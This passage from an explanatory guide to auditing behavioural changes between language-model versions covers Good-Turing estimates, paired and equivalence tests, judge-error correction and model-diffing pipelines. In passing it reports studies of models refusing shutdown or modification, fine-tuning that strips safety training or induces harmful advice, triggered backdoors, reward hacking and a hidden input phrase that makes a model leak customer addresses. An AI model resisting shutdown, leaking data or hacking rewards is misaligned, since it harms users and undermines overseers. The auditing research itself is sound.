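Most audits find some differences, so the zero-difference bound does not apply to them. The auditor may still want to know how likely further testing is to reveal a new kind of difference. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) answers the equivalent question for software with a method from ecology. A biologist who traps insects in a rainforest can estimate how many insects there belong to species not yet caught from the number of species caught exactly once.

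If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test shows a new kind is

U = f₁ / n.

Alan Turing developed the Good–Turing estimate during the Second World War while working on the Enigma cipher. It estimates the probability that the next test shows a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests, n. Let q_j be the probability that a test shows kind j. Kind j is absent from n tests and then appears in the next one with probability q_j(1 − q_j)^n, so the probability of a new kind is the sum of these terms over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of n q_j(1 − q_j)^(n−1). Dividing that by n gives the sum of q_j(1 − q_j)^(n−1), which is almost the same.

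Böhme illustrates the estimate with a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on random inputs to find security flaws. The target was a library that decodes images, and a "species" was an input's path through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes, so any input that caused one would have to belong to an unseen species. The estimated chance of a crash on the next input was therefore also at most about 8 in ten million.

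In an audit, the species are kinds of difference, and "no difference" counts as one more kind. Suppose the shop's auditor replays 2,000 conversations with these results:

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No difference | 1,880 |
| New version leaves out the greeting | 70 |
| New version leaves out the deadline for returns | 30 |
| New version asks for the order number twice | 11 |
| Two other kinds, seen twice each | 4 |
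| Five other kinds, seen once each | 5 |

The estimate is 5/2,000, or 0.25%, so the auditor can expect to run about 400 more tests before seeing another new kind. The chance that the next test shows a new harmful kind is at most the chance that it shows any new kind. But with only five kinds seen once, the estimate is rough, and unlike the 3/n bound it includes no margin for an unlucky sample. It also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the differences. If the auditor merged the five rare kinds into one called "wrong details", no kind would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall to zero. The auditor should fix the sorting rules before counting, and make the kinds narrow enough that none includes both harmless and harmful differences.

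The number of kinds that remain unseen is harder to estimate. Böhme estimates the total by adding about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds already seen, where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the shop, this adds 25/4, or about six more kinds. In the fuzzing example, the formula implied a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and Böhme estimated the total at 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was almost a fifth higher than that, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths the fuzzer had found by the end of the week.

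Böhme's framework assumes that the same input always produces the same species, which is not true of a language model. The framework can still handle random programs by treating every random choice as part of the input. Each test then samples both a prompt and the random choices made in that run, and the Good–Turing estimate remains valid as long as the auditor draws a new prompt for each test.

The framework also assumes that the method of choosing inputs doesn't change during testing. The fuzzer violated this assumption by keeping inputs that reached new paths and varying them. In trials on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on. That result may not hold for an auditor who reads each difference and then writes more prompts like the one that caused it, but the auditor can leave these follow-up tests out of the count.

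### When the guarantees lapse

All these results apply to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Chen, Tse and Yu list reasons to doubt that real use will match the tests: nobody has usage data for a new product, different customers use the same product differently, and habits change. In their own analysis, they therefore sample evenly from all possible inputs. An auditor can't do this for a chatbot, because almost every possible string of characters is gibberish, and so has to rely on some record of use.

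If only the mix of classes changes, the auditor can reweight the old results instead of running new tests. Suppose the small class in the earlier example grows from 10% to 40% of use. With observed rates of 0.4% in the large class and 4% in the small one, the estimated overall rate rises from 0.76% to 0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.84%. Reweighting fails when the inputs within a class change. For example, a new kind of fraud might bring the shop many messages about hacked accounts that are unlike any in last month's records. The measured rate for account security would not apply to those messages.

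A looser bound still holds after a limited change of that sort. If no input becomes more than r times as common as it was in the tested distribution, the overall difference rate can grow by a factor of at most r. After 500 clean tests, an auditor who is confident that nothing will become more than three times as common can still claim a limit of 1.8%. That confidence rests on a judgement about future users, which the 500 tests cannot support, and the claim does not hold at all for inputs missing from the old records.

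An attacker can send any input as often as they like. If the new version reveals customers' addresses in response to a strange phrase that occurs in one conversation in a million, 500 random tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the bound of 0.6% will be correct for ordinary customers. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it in every message, so the failure rate in their conversations will be 100%.

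## Measuring the difference within each class

After running both versions on the chosen prompts, the auditor has a pair of replies for every prompt in a class and must reduce each pair to something countable. The choice of measure determines which changes the audit can detect.

Exact text comparison is the simplest measure, because a program can do it without a judge. It suits short outputs in a fixed format, such as a category label or a refund amount. In free text, it flags almost every pair as different, and the number of differences doesn't show whether any of them matter.

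A labelled property, such as refusal, is easy to count and explain, but it leaves out everything else about the reply. If both versions answer a question about sleeping pills, they get the same label even if only one gives a safe dose. The boundaries between labels also affect which changes are detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models whether they would accept being stopped or modified, and counted only clear acceptance as aligned. A model that moved from conditional acceptance to outright refusal would get the same score.

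A graded score can catch such partial changes, so Kaplan also had a second model rate replies from 1 to 7. But if half the replies in a class rise from 4 to 7 and the other half fall from 4 to 1, the average stays at 4.

In a preference comparison, a judge reads both replies and picks the better one. This can reveal small differences, but it doesn't show how good either version is, since one can win most comparisons while both give dangerous advice. Judges may also favour the reply they read first, so the auditor should show each pair in both orders. The auditor should also hide which version wrote each reply.

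### Working through one class

Suppose a class contains 400 medical questions sent to a general chatbot. The auditor runs each version once per question and labels every reply as a refusal or an answer. For now, assume that the labels are correct.

| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Old version answers | 8 | 332 | 340 |
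| Total | 46 | 354 | 400 |

The refusal rate fell from 15% to 11.5%, or by 3.5 percentage points. To find out how precise this figure is, the auditor gives each prompt a score d: 1 if it changed from refusal to answer, −1 if it changed the other way, and 0 if it did not change. The average score is (22 − 8)/400 = 0.035, and its standard error is

SE = √(Var(d)/n) = √(0.074/400) = 0.0136,

where Var(d) is the variance of the scores and n the number of prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.8 to 6.2 points. The method that produces such intervals captures the true value in about 95% of repeated audits.

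This is a paired analysis, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. An unpaired analysis treats the two refusal rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts:

SE = √(0.15 × 0.85/400 + 0.115 × 0.885/400) = 0.0239.

The interval then runs from −1.2 to 8.2 points. It includes zero, so the auditor could not tell from the same data whether refusals had become more or less common.

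Pairing helps because the two versions tend to refuse the same questions. A sample that happens to contain many alarming questions raises both refusal rates, and subtracting one version's result from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation. In this class, pairing removes about two thirds of the variance, so an auditor who ignored the pairs would need about three times as many prompts for the same precision.

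McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same comparison. It uses only the 30 prompts that changed. If the overall refusal rate had stayed the same, a changed prompt would be equally likely to have gone in either direction, like a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 is

p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{8} C(30, k)/2³⁰ = 0.016,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 30. The test detects only a net change. If 100 prompts had gone each way, p would be 1, even though half the class had changed.

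### Repeated runs and related prompts

Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance alone. Miller separates this randomness from real differences between the versions:

SE² = (ω² + σ²_old/K_old + σ²_new/K_new)/n.

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the versions. Each σ² is the average variance between repeated runs of one version on the same prompt, and each K is the number of runs per prompt.

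Comparing two runs of the same version gives σ². If two runs of the old version get different labels on 4% of the prompts, σ²_old is half of that, or 0.02. If the new version is equally variable, randomness accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.074, which leaves 0.034 for ω².

| Design | Total runs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one run per version | 800 | 2.7 points |
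| 400 prompts, two runs per version | 1,600 | 2.3 points |
| 800 prompts, one run per version | 1,600 | 1.9 points |
| 400 prompts, five runs per version | 4,000 | 2.0 points |

New prompts are a better use of the budget than repeated runs when the auditor can get them. Repeated runs help most when prompts are scarce and replies vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, with only 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The auditor should average the runs for each prompt before calculating the standard error, because ten replies to one question are not ten independent observations.

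Lowering the temperature would also make replies less variable, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Doing so can change the average score and turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

Prompts can also be related to each other. If the 400 prompts are really 80 questions in five wordings each, a question that changes in one wording will probably change in others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

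SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)),

where d̄ is the average score, c runs over the clusters (here, the 80 questions), and i and j run over the prompts in each cluster. When scores within a cluster rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With a correlation of 0.3 between wordings, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the interval widens to between −0.5 and 7.5 points. The p-value of 0.016 would no longer hold either, because McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent.

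The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage. Kaplan used six wordings of each of 30 questions and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. In a replay of recorded conversations, all prefixes from one customer should form one cluster. The software library *evalci* (2026) carries out paired and clustered comparisons.

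### Testing twelve classes at once

The result looks weaker if the medical questions are one of 12 classes tested. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042, and the p-value of 0.016 does not meet it. With 30 changed prompts, a split of 23 to 7 would narrowly miss the threshold (p = 0.0052), and a split of 24 to 6 would meet it.

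The auditor should then treat the fall in refusals as a lead and test this class again with new prompts. Since the second test covers only one class, it can use the ordinary 5% threshold. The number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ with 80% probability is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ².

For a difference of 3.5 points, this gives about 470 prompts. But a class that stands out among 12 probably does so partly by luck, so its first estimate tends to be too large. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that training on harmful advice made a model's answers about 18 points less aligned on questions about self-interest. The drop was 12 points on newly written questions. An auditor who allows for similar shrinkage and plans to detect a difference of 2.5 points needs about 930 prompts.

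### Counting negative flips

Fewer refusals may be an improvement or a fault, depending on which questions the chatbot should refuse. If the auditor knows the right response to each prompt, they can count the negative flips.

The term comes from research on backward-compatible updates, which aim not to break anything that relied on the old version. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied updates to image classifiers and defined the negative flip rate as

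NFR = (number of inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong)/(number of all inputs).

Sheng and Lu divide instead by the number of inputs the old version got right. The two definitions can give very different figures, so an audit has to state which denominator it uses. If the chatbot should have refused all 400 medical questions, there are 22 negative flips. That is 5.5% by the original definition, but 37% of the 60 questions the old version handled correctly. If all the questions were harmless, the eight new refusals are the negative flips, and the rates are 2.0% and 2.4%.

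Retraining alone produces negative flips. Yan and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy. Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the inputs that the old one got right. In one experiment, this cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new classifier's error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points.

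Researchers now also measure negative flips when language-model systems change in ways other than a version update. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts them query by query when developers replace the component that retrieves documents. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to check that a model keeps its correct answers when it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

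With a single run per version, some flips are noise. If each version disagrees with itself on 4% of the medical questions, chance alone would produce about eight changes in each direction, which could account for all eight new refusals. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared single answers at temperature zero with ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Of the 329 questions flagged as changed using single answers, 83 were classed as noise using the repeated runs. The single-answer comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions classed as changed using the repeated runs.

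These figures are approximate because Cacioli applied the same noise threshold to every question, counting a shift of two or more correct answers in ten as a change. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a shift that large will occur by chance about half the time. The threshold suits questions that a model almost always gets right or wrong, but is too lenient for those in between.

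Ma and colleagues found many flips among answers that models gave consistently. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that the link between flips and low confidence depends on the task. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the old version was less confident about a flipped answer than about an unflipped one in 74% to 84% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. On one set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%.

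### When a test finds no difference

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small. Kaplan gave 35 harmful requests to a small open model before and after fine-tuning it on correct medical advice. Refusals fell from 87% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. With so few requests, Kaplan's comparisons could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points.

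To show that a difference is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. It begins with a margin, the largest difference that the deployer is willing to accept, which the deployer should set before seeing the results. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, so the auditor needs evidence to reject it. In practice:

1. Choose a margin m, such as 5 percentage points.
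2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, using 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96.
3. Conclude that the versions are equivalent within the margin only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the equivalence range. For the medical questions, it runs from 1.3 to 5.7 points, so the auditor can claim equivalence within 6 points but not within 5. The change is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but it can still be small enough to accept.

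Suppose that in another class, three of 50 prompts changed from refusal to answer and two changed the other way. McNemar's test gives p = 1, but an auditor can't conclude from this that nothing changed. The 90% interval for the drop in the refusal rate runs roughly from −5 to 9 percentage points, so refusals may have become considerably less common.

Narrower margins require more prompts. If 7.5% of prompts change but the changes balance out exactly, the auditor needs about 260 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 1,600 for a margin of 2 points. If only a fall in refusals would do harm, the auditor need only show that refusals haven't fallen by more than the margin. The single claim that all 12 classes are equivalent doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because every class must pass its test before the auditor can make that claim.

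A finding of equivalence applies only to the configuration the auditor tested. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct medical advice and another on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When both copies reasoned before answering, their scores on the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the copy trained on mostly harmful advice scored 30 points lower.

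### Testing for a shift as the results come in

An auditor who checks for significance after every batch of prompts, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks. The test also has a tolerance, so small changes don't trigger it.

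The test works like a series of bets that the versions differ. A scoring program first gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ then converts each score into a number that is always less than 0.5 in size. If b is the score of the old version's reply to a prompt and b′ that of the new version's, the bettor's stake is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε),

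where ε is the tolerance. The network learns from earlier prompts which scores are more common in which version, but must place each bet before seeing the next pair. The stake starts at 1, and the test reports a shift when it reaches 1/α, or 20 at the 5% level. If the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

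Suppose the network gives 0.2 to a refusal and −0.2 to an answer. With zero tolerance, a medical question that changes from refusal to answer multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one that changes the other way multiplies it by 0.6. After all 400 questions, 22 have changed the first way and 8 the second, so the stake is 1.4²² × 0.6⁸, or about 27.5, and the test reports a shift. If the network had given 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the stake would have ended at about 9, and the test would have missed the change.

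With these bets, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a change of 2.5 points in the refusal rate. Dividing the stake by exp(0.01) at each of the 400 questions reduces its final value to about 0.5. The data therefore don't show that the change exceeds 2.5 points, which agrees with the confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.2 points.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saved ten altered versions of each, and compared their toxicity with that of the originals. They ran the test with zero tolerance 48 times per altered version, on up to 2,000 prompts each time. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, and needed fewer prompts when the change was larger. When they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, fewer than 5% of runs raised a false alarm.

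They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks and set the tolerance to about 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five changes in every run. In a separate translation experiment, they set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model after 100 prompts in nearly all of the 32 runs.

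The tolerance is harder to interpret than a margin in percentage points, because it is a distance defined by what the network can learn. The test also compares only the overall distribution of scores in each version. If an update made half the replies more toxic and the other half less toxic by the same amount, the test could miss the change, so an auditor should run it separately in each class. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

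A result within the tolerance does not establish equivalence, because this test treats the change as tolerable until the data show otherwise. This suits an alarm that runs continuously. An equivalence test, which treats the change as intolerable until the data show otherwise, suits a decision about whether to release a new version.

### Errors made by the judge

So far the labels have been correct, but a judge makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a refusal as a refusal, and its specificity is the probability that it recognises an answer as an answer. If θ is a version's true refusal rate, the judge will report a rate of

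p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

p_old − p_new = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (θ_old − θ_new).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85, so a true fall of 3.5 points appears as a fall of about 3.0. The judge's errors shrink the difference and make the versions look more alike than they are, even though the false refusals it adds to both versions cancel. The formula therefore only partly supports Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same before and after the change.

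Equal errors also don't cancel when the auditor counts individual changes. Suppose the two versions behave identically, both refusing the same 15% of the 400 questions. If a judge with these error rates makes its mistakes independently on each reply, it will label the two replies differently in about 43 pairs. The net difference will average zero, but the auditor will wrongly count those pairs as changes in behaviour.

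When the judge's error rates differ between versions, it can also create a net difference. Suppose both versions refuse 15% of questions, but the old one adds warnings that the judge sometimes mistakes for refusals. If specificity is 95% on the old version and 98% on the new one, the judge will report refusal rates of 17.8% and 15.2%. More prompts would only make this false drop look more certain. Updates often change the tone and length of replies, so an auditor can't assume that a judge is equally accurate on both versions.

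*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe a correction that solves the first formula for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The auditor estimates the sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled. In the example, using each version's own specificity brings both rates back to 15%. Using the old version's specificity for both would put the new version at 12%, so the false drop would grow slightly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge treats them all alike, and that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

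It also needs enough labels of each kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The confidence interval should include uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and these two error rates. In a differential audit, the judge's error rates can be the largest source of uncertainty. If people label 100 answers from each version and find a specificity of about 95% for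 both, the uncertainty in the two specificity estimates alone adds a standard error of about 3 points to the corrected difference, compared with 1.4 points from the choice of prompts.

People should therefore concentrate on labelling the pairs that determine the result. For the medical questions, they could label both replies in all 30 pairs where the judge reported a change, and in a random fifth of the other 370. Each missed change found in that fifth would count as five, which would move the estimate by 5/400, or 1.25 percentage points. If any turn up, the auditor should label more of the pairs that the judge marked as unchanged.

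The people who check the judge shouldn't see its labels or know which version wrote a reply. In the study of recommenders, the form showed reviewers the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Kaplan hid the judge's labels, but in the main check an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies and the human reviewer labelled only 20. The judge agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, and had more trouble with replies that misunderstood the question. When it scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but a judge that repeats its mistakes would do equally well.

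A judge may sometimes, but not always, favour models from its own developer. In the study of recommenders, the judge's reported rate was too low by 4.1 points on items from a model by the same company and by 3.9 points on items from three other models. That 0.2-point gap is well within chance. The judge never saw which model had produced an item, and each item was only a title. Chatbot replies are longer and give a judge more to recognise, so the result may not apply to them.

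## Finding differences that no class was built to catch

The measures described so far count only what the auditor has already decided to look for. For example, a label for refusals will not show that the new version flatters users, and a class of medical questions will not show that it now answers programming questions with tables. A test can also miss a change if it records too little of the reply. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that many tests of a model's personality record only a "yes" or "no", although two models that both start with "yes" may then justify it quite differently.

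Model diffing is an automatic search for systematic differences between two models. In the output-based form, an auditor sends both versions the same varied prompts, and a program turns the pairs of replies into hypotheses such as "the new version does X more". This works on hosted models because it needs only their replies. OpenAI's search for new misbehaviour, which would have caught calculator hacking before release, has a similar purpose. Other methods compare the models' internal activations, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does.

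### Having a language model describe the differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to automate the work of reading pairs of replies from two chatbots and noting how they differ. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs, five at a time, proposes scales on which the replies differ, such as "formal to friendly", and condenses them into a short list. Two cheaper models then judge new pairs on each scale. They read every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops any scale on which the judges hardly agree or the chatbots hardly differ. A simple classifier then uses the scores on the remaining scales to predict which chatbot wrote which reply, and GPT-4o looks for further differences in the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

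After three rounds on conversations comparing Llama 3 with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 80% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on ChatGPT and human answers that 200 annotators had already compared. VibeCheck recovered most of the annotators' observations, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and sticks to the literal question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o failed to detect these faults because it shares them. They also warn that repeated runs can produce different lists.

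Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a similar pipeline that reads every pair:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two replies and lists the differences, stating which model shows each property more.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It then clusters the descriptions by meaning.
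3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the cluster's differences point to. If fewer than 65% point to the same model, it discards the cluster.

Reading every pair helps find rare changes. If a change affects 3.4% of replies, a random sample of 20 pairs has an even chance of containing no examples, while 1,000 pairs will contain about 34.

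The last step can discard real differences. Suppose the new version gives longer answers to medical questions and shorter ones to legal questions. Both changes end up in one cluster, and the program discards it as noise because the directions split evenly. An auditor should therefore also run the pipeline separately within each large class.

### Counting concepts with a sparse autoencoder

The second pipeline, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), passes all the replies through a third model, the "reader", and counts which concepts appear in its internal activations.

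When a language model processes a token, it represents the token and its context as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number in this list rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. If x is the original list, the autoencoder computes

a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

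where a is the longer list, x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from it, and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that x̂ comes close to x while few entries of a are active at once. Under this constraint, each entry tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To name an entry, the researchers show a language model ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common.

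The comparison of two versions then has five steps:

1. Run every reply through the reader, and record each entry's highest value in that reply.
2. For each entry, calculate the share of each version's replies in which it is active.
3. Subtract one share from the other, and keep the entries with the largest differences.
4. Write fresh labels for the top 200 entries, and have a language model summarise them in at most ten hypotheses.
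5. Have a judge check every reply for each hypothesised property.

When Jiang and colleagues compared Grok 4 with nine other models, their leading hypothesis was that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often. The judge estimated the difference at 20 percentage points. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as their method, partly because their method's reader processes each reply only once, however many models the auditor compares.

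The pipeline can only find concepts that its autoencoder has learned. The reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with a published autoencoder of 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of them. They suggest the other descriptions may be missing because the company that trained the autoencoder removed many features related to harmful content. If so, a safety auditor using it would miss some of the most important concepts.

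### What the two pipelines found and missed

Kempf and colleagues tested both pipelines on three pairs of models. They used replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat to generate hypotheses and replies to another 500 to test them. They also changed the second pipeline so that the reader saw each prompt along with the reply, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the prompt was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?"

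For each hypothesis and each of the 500 prompts, a judge picked the model whose reply showed the behaviour more, or neither. It did not know which model the hypothesis named. The researchers then calculated

frequency = (prompts where the judge picked either model)/(all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the judge picked the model named in the hypothesis)/(prompts where the judge picked either model).

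If a hypothesis is worthless, its accuracy will be about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had combined the two quantities by subtracting one model's rate from the other's. With this judge, the equivalent is

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

This gives 10% both for a behaviour that appears on a tenth of prompts, always in the same model, and for one that the judge sees on every prompt but attributes to the named model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare, serious faults needs to tell these apart.

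The first pair was Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model misbehave in other areas too. The second was Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview, whose differences nobody had documented. These are some of the first pipeline's hypotheses:

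| Model | Hypothesis: compared with the other model, it... | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | invents facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | gives much shorter replies | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
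| Gemini preview | presents information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The judge found a difference in harmful advice on 17 of the 500 prompts and attributed it to the fine-tuned Qwen every time. By the same reasoning as for a clean test result, 17 correct verdicts out of 17 give 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 84%. The combined measure would be 3.4 points for harmful advice and 73 for shorter replies, so ranking hypotheses by it would put the most serious finding near the bottom.

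The autoencoder pipeline also detected the harmful advice, but some of its descriptions were odd, such as that the fine-tuned model used more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. It failed to report the difference in length, although the fine-tuned Qwen's replies averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496. It generally described particular symbols and words, while the first pipeline described behaviour. The two pipelines did about equally well on accuracy and frequency.

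Neither pipeline found that Gemma had learned to assume the user was a woman. The training had worked, since the model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But when a model rated the 1,000 WildChat prompts, it rated only 57 as likely to bring out the assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 replies to each of these 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a woman, and the difference between the models was not significant. They got the same result with 513 suitable prompts taken from almost 20,000. The pipelines missed the change because it hardly showed in the replies they were given, and prompts chosen to bring it out might have exposed it. The judge was also unreliable on this question. It labelled one packing guide with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another with the same phrase.

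For Gemini, the researchers confirmed the leading findings by searching the replies for formatting codes. The share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Based on the judge's verdicts, the difference in table use was 10.6 percentage points, reasonably close to the 13.2 in the direct count. Other hypotheses about Gemini were weaker, with an average accuracy of 63% for the first pipeline and 72% for the second, compared with over 87% for both on the fine-tuned models. An ordinary update may well be harder to describe than a change researchers deliberately trained into a model. Kempf and colleagues conclude that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

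### Finding text that one model predicts better

An auditor who can obtain the models' probabilities doesn't need to generate replies. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches existing text for kinds of context in which one model gives the actual next word a higher probability than the other does.

The researchers use about 80 million words from websites, books, academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and computer code. Each word becomes a list of 770 numbers, of which 768 represent its meaning in context and the last two are the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder trained on these lists learns 3,000 features. The researchers increase the weight of the two probabilities because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them. For each feature, they examine up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. They keep the feature if the median gap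 between the two probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other. A language model then describes what the words have in common, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

Perplexity, the usual overall measure of prediction, is exp(−average log-probability per word), and lower is better. On this text, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.9, and its chat version had 13.9. The chat version predicted worse overall but better in 17 of the 26 features that BehaviorBox found, for example on conversational phrases. An auditor with only the perplexity figures would miss these improvements. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity but differed on more features than any other pair.

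A model can predict a word well without writing it often, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked eight of their findings on 500 freely generated texts from each of two models. Six of the eight strings, such as tabs and commas, were significantly more common in the output of the model expected to use them more. Only three of these differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

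Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the two Gemini versions. They looked for the points in a reply where the models' probabilities for the next token diverged most, then had both models continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading was in bold or marked with hash signs.

### Confirming hypotheses on separate data

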